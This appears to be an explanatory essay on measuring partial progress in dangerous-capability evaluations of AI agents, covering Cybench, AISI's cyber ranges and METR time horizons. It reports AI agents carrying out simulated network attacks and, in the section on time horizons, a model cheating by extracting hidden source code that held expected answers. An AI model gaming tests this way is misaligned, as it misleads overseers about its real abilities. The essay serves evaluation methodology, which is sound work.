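In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to AI did not significantly change how many people finished the core sequence, but people with access tended to get further through each task. An assessor who recorded only completions would have missed this difference. Tests of AI agents on long tasks have the same problem, because a model can improve a great deal while still failing every run.

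A pass-or-fail score measures the final outcome, which is what matters. If an office AI system trying to leak a price list to a competitor finds the list but never gets a copy out, the competitor receives nothing. But when the pass rate is near zero, the score provides very little information.

### What ten failures can hide

Suppose the system attempts the whole theft ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. Ten failures therefore don't rule out a 25% success rate. A hundred failures would lower the highest success rate we couldn't rule out to about 3%, but a single long run can take more than a day.

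The pass rate also stays low until the agent's chance of success at each step is high. The next table assumes a 32-step task in which that chance is the same at every step and a run ends at the first failure.

| Chance at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

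An agent whose success rate on each step improves from 80% to 90% gets more than twice as far through the task, but an assessor who runs it ten times before and after the improvement will probably see no completions in either set. If the rate then improves from 90% to 98%, the agent's chance of finishing the task rises from 3% to 52%. An assessor who tracked only the pass rate would think a dangerous ability had appeared suddenly.

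### Different scores for the same runs

Assessors have two main ways to give credit for part of a task. They can record *milestones*, which are intermediate states such as "has access to the file server", while the agent works towards the final goal undisturbed. Or they can divide the task into *subtasks*, parts that they pose and score separately, often with hints. For a task whose steps come in a fixed order, milestones allow at least four scores:

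- Completion rate = runs that finish ÷ all runs
- Average steps = steps completed in all runs ÷ number of runs
- Time-weighted progress = human time for the completed steps ÷ human time for all the steps, averaged over the runs
- Success rate at a step = runs that complete the step ÷ runs that reach it

Suppose two agents attempt a ten-step task. Agent A stops after step 1 in half its runs and completes the task in the other half. Agent B stops after step 5 in half its runs and after step 6 in the other half.

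| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 50% | 0% |
| Average steps | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Success rate at each step | 50% at step 2, 100% at the others | 100% at steps 1 to 5, 50% at step 6, 0% at step 7, unknown after that |

The average makes the agents look equal, although only one of them ever causes the harm. Their success rates at each step show the difference, and an assessor can calculate the other two scores from them. If c₁ is the success rate at step 1, c₂ the rate at step 2 among runs that reached it, and so on up to cₙ, then

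completion rate = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

average steps = c₁ + c₁c₂ + … + c₁c₂…cₙ

The steps don't have to be independent, because these rates are conditional on the earlier steps.

The step rates also help show how much a user's help would improve an agent's success rate. Agent A fails only at step 2, so a user who can do that step himself would raise the success rate from 50% to 100%. Nobody has seen Agent B attempt steps 8 to 10, so it's unclear whether it would succeed if a user got it past step 7. To find out, the assessor would have to start it at step 8 with the earlier steps already completed.

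The main weakness of this score is that it provides little data on later steps. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of ten steps, then of 20 runs, only two or three will reach step 5 and probably none will reach step 10. Starting some runs part-way through provides more data on the later steps, but as in a stage test, the agent then doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier work.

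### Subtasks and hints in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions, divided them into subtasks, and introduced a version with hints. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page. Its subtasks are five questions, the first being which file contains the login details and the last being what the flag is. SaferAI later used Cybench scores in its cyber risk models.

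The agent attempts each task in two ways, with and without the subtasks, and receives three scores:

- Unguided: 1 if it finds the flag without any subtasks, otherwise 0
- Subtask-guided: 1 if it finds the flag after working through the earlier subtasks, otherwise 0
- Subtask: the share of subtasks it answers correctly

The final subtask is the same as the original task, so the gap between the guided and unguided scores measures the effect of the hints. These are four of the eight models in the study, with one attempt at each task:

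| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

A different model leads on each score. o1-preview answered the most subtasks but found the flag in only four of the 40 tasks, with or without guidance, so it must have been good at the early questions but poor at combining the answers. GPT-4o ranked fourth of the eight models on subtasks but first at finding the flag with guidance. The differences at the top are small, since one task is worth 2.5 percentage points, but an assessor could have named any of three models the most dangerous, depending on which score they chose.

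Three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved one fewer task with guidance. Chance could easily explain this difference. The action limits also differed. An agent could take 15 actions in an unguided run but only five on each subtask, so a guided agent had less room to experiment on the last and hardest part.

Hints can change a task more than the assessor intends. In the login example, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer when asked which file contained the flaw. The next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered that question and all the later ones correctly, so it received four-fifths of the subtask credit and full credit for the guided task. The order of the questions also gave the model a plan, which an agent working alone would have to make for itself.

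Whether this is a fault depends on the actor in the threat model. The guided score is closer to the real situation if a skilled person would tell the model which file to look at, while the unguided score is closer if the actor is a novice or an agent acting alone.

The guided scores gave some early warning. No model solved an unguided task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With subtasks, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours, though with a different set of tools and the best of three attempts. An assessor could have read this as a sign that the models already had most of what longer tasks required.

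Models have since become able to solve most of Cybench's 40 tasks. *Section 3*, a web version of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives average single-attempt success rates on 35 of them: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about frontier models. It is still useful as a minimum standard, because a model that fails it is well behind the frontier.

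### Measuring help in bits

A few months before Cybench, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published dangerous capability tests that combined milestones with a measure of human help. They tested Gemini 1.0 models on tasks that included some an agent would need to do in order to spread. When an agent couldn't finish a task alone, a human expert could help, and the team estimated how many bits of information the expert had to supply.

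One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. If an agent proposes N actions and the expert picks one, the expert supplies at most log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight supplies at most three bits. Five such choices in a task supply at most 15 bits. An agent that chose at random among the same options would get all five right about once in 32,768 attempts. Real agents don't choose at random, so the number of bits gives only a rough idea of how far an agent is from succeeding alone.

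This measure is more informative than counting hints because it distinguishes an expert who confirms a good idea from one who dictates a page of commands. However, it doesn't measure how rare the expert's knowledge is. Picking the right one of two commands supplies a single bit, whether any office worker could do it or only a specialist with ten years' experience. A novice using the model would be stuck if the choice required a specialist.

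### The 32-step range

AISI scores its longest cyber tests by the number of steps completed. Its cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a cyber range and never finished it. By completion rate alone, it would have scored zero, the same as GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

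Given these figures, the seven attempts that Mythos Preview didn't finish must have averaged about 18 steps. The overall average of 22 mixes complete attacks with runs that ended a little past halfway, so it doesn't describe a typical run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar average with a slightly different mix. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts its average at about 22 steps, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 complete attacks in 10.

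The steps are probably not equally hard. If Opus 4.6 had the same chance of success at every step, an average of 16 steps would correspond to finishing about 22% of runs, and ten runs in a row would all fail only about 9% of the time. It finished none of its ten runs, which suggests that the later steps are harder, but ten runs provide only weak evidence.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one between the older version's 3 and the newer version's 6 would still arise about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, which makes this better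 evidence of improvement.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It was still harder than the 32-step range, so step counts are not a reliable way to compare the difficulty of ranges. The earlier failures on Cooling Tower show why it helps to record where a run ends. From a plain fail, an assessor might have concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial equipment. AISI warned against this conclusion because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the equipment. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate, an outsider, could not estimate a trend for Cooling Tower because they had no detailed information on partial progress.

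### Where a run ends, and why

A model's average also depends on when the assessor stops it. AISI limits each run on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared results at different limits on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. Newer models usually gained more from a higher limit, so a test with a low limit can increasingly understate how much models have improved. The paper recommends reporting scores over a range of limits instead of at one.

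The right token limit again depends on the actor. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, which the temp in the office could afford. A much lower limit would save the assessor money but wouldn't reflect any limit the temp faces.

Even a full progress curve doesn't show why a model failed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on average up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the curve can't show whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long operation. An assessor could distinguish these explanations by starting GLM-5.2 fresh from step 12. If it usually succeeds there, the length of the task was probably the problem.

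AISI told the models in its cyber tests whether they had completed the whole task, but gave them no signal about partial progress. This is a good rule for milestones in general, because telling an agent that it has passed a milestone also gives it a hint that it is on the right path.

### Steps of unequal size

Averaging across steps gives each step equal weight. In The Last Ones, a step represents 37.5 minutes of expert work on average, but a five-minute step would count as much as a five-hour one.

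How the designer divides a task into steps can therefore change the score. If the designer of the ten-step task splits step 1, which both agents always complete, into five smaller steps, the task has 14 steps and each agent completes an average of 9.5. Their average progress rises from 55% to 68%, although neither agent has improved.

Weighting steps by human time makes the score less sensitive to such choices, because dividing a step also divides its weight. Suppose a person needs 5.5 hours for step 7 of the original task and half an hour for each of the others. Agent A's progress is then 52.5% and Agent B's is 27.5%, which better reflects Agent B's inability to do step 7. But if step 3 is the one that takes 5.5 hours, Agent A stays at 52.5% while Agent B rises to 77.5%, even though Agent A is the one that completes attacks. Time weights measure how much human work an agent replaces rather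 than how close it is to the goal.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult the task is for AI. AISI says that models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find difficult. The times are uncertain too. For its suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more.

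A developer arguing that a model can't complete an attack should focus most on the necessary step with the lowest success rate, whatever its length, because that step limits the model's overall chance of success.

### Shortcuts

Milestones are based on the route the designer had in mind. Suppose the assessor in the office expects the temp's AI system to get a password, log in to the file server, search its folders and copy the list. The system instead finds a copy of the list in the shared scanner's memory and sends that out. It has succeeded but passed only one of the four milestones, and a score based on the average number of steps completed would put it below a system that logged in, searched and got no further.

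AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, had a real shortcut. The range, whose results AISI published in December 2026, simulates a better-protected company network, and models have to take control of its research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the router's settings let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which the designers had intended it to do. A milestone for breaking into one of those machines would have been marked as failed even though the attack succeeded.

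The simplest correction is to give full credit to any run that reaches the goal. For other runs, an assessor can credit a milestone once the agent has whatever the milestone was meant to provide. For example, an agent that reads the file server's contents from a backup would get credit for the login milestone without logging in. The assessor can also use only milestones that every route must pass, which are the blocking sets with a single leaf. This leaves fewer milestones and makes the score coarser, but an agent can skip one only by finding a route that is missing from the tree.

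An assessor would have no ready-made list of steps for the Zero Energy range. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that AISI deliberately planted no route to the goal, so the models had to find one that the designers didn't know about. This makes the range more realistic but partial progress harder to define. If a model fails, a reviewer has to read its transcript and judge whether it was getting closer to a working route.

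### Missing defenders

All the results on The Last Ones come from a network with no security staff, where setting off an alarm carries no penalty for the agent. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has access to.

Leaving out defenders could greatly exaggerate an agent's success, especially on long tasks. Suppose an agent always completes the 32-step attack on an undefended range. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the agent would succeed only about 19% of the time. With the same chance per step, it would succeed about 70% of the time on a seven-step attack. The agent might also behave differently with defenders present. On an undefended range it can try every possible way in, so an assessor who wants to know whether it can be discreet has to penalise it for noise, for example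 by ending the run at the first alarm that a security team would probably act on.

This gap has become more important because the best models now score close to the maximum, which makes them hard to tell apart. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, and both it and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range on average.

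The models' results differed again on Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while OpenAI's newer models completed every run that wasn't interrupted (12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra). Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of a true success rate above about 78% on that network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs used the same one, with the same mistake in its router.

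The range has automated protection on its machines but still has no security team, and AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

Both models score 100%, so comparing them requires another measure. Help Net Security gives the median time and cost of a successful run: 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Speed also matters when there are defenders, because a faster attack leaves them less time to respond.

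### One model, three time horizons

METR scores models by the length of the tasks they can do. Its 50% *time horizon* is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. AISI prefers the 80% horizon for its cyber tasks, which is always shorter. If k is 1, it is a quarter as long, so readers shouldn't compare the two kinds directly.

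The curve depends on which attempts count as successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same agent set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

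| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the choice of how to treat cheating changes the value as much as about 19 months of AI progress would.

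Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the assessor discards the four attempts. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, within it under the second, and exactly at it under the third.

A model is probably most likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve properly, so discarding the attempts in which it cheated biases the evaluation toward easier tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

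METR's standard rule makes sense for a claim about software work, because real projects have no hidden answer. In the office test, an AI system that read the location of the price list from the assessor's scoring program would not have shown that it could search a network, but it would have shown that it could find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, which is relevant to another leaf of the same tree. A cyber assessor should therefore record such a run as a failure on the intended step and as evidence about that other leaf.

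The boundary between a cheat and a shortcut depends on the instructions. AISI counted the runs on Zero Energy as successes even though the models benefited from its mistake, because it had given them a goal and no rules about how to reach it. If the instructions had required the models to start with the outward-facing machines, the same actions would have been cheating. METR says the wording of a task and the prompts around it can also affect how often a model cheats, so an assessor has to set the rules before the test and explain them to the model.

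METR does not consider any of its three values a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks.
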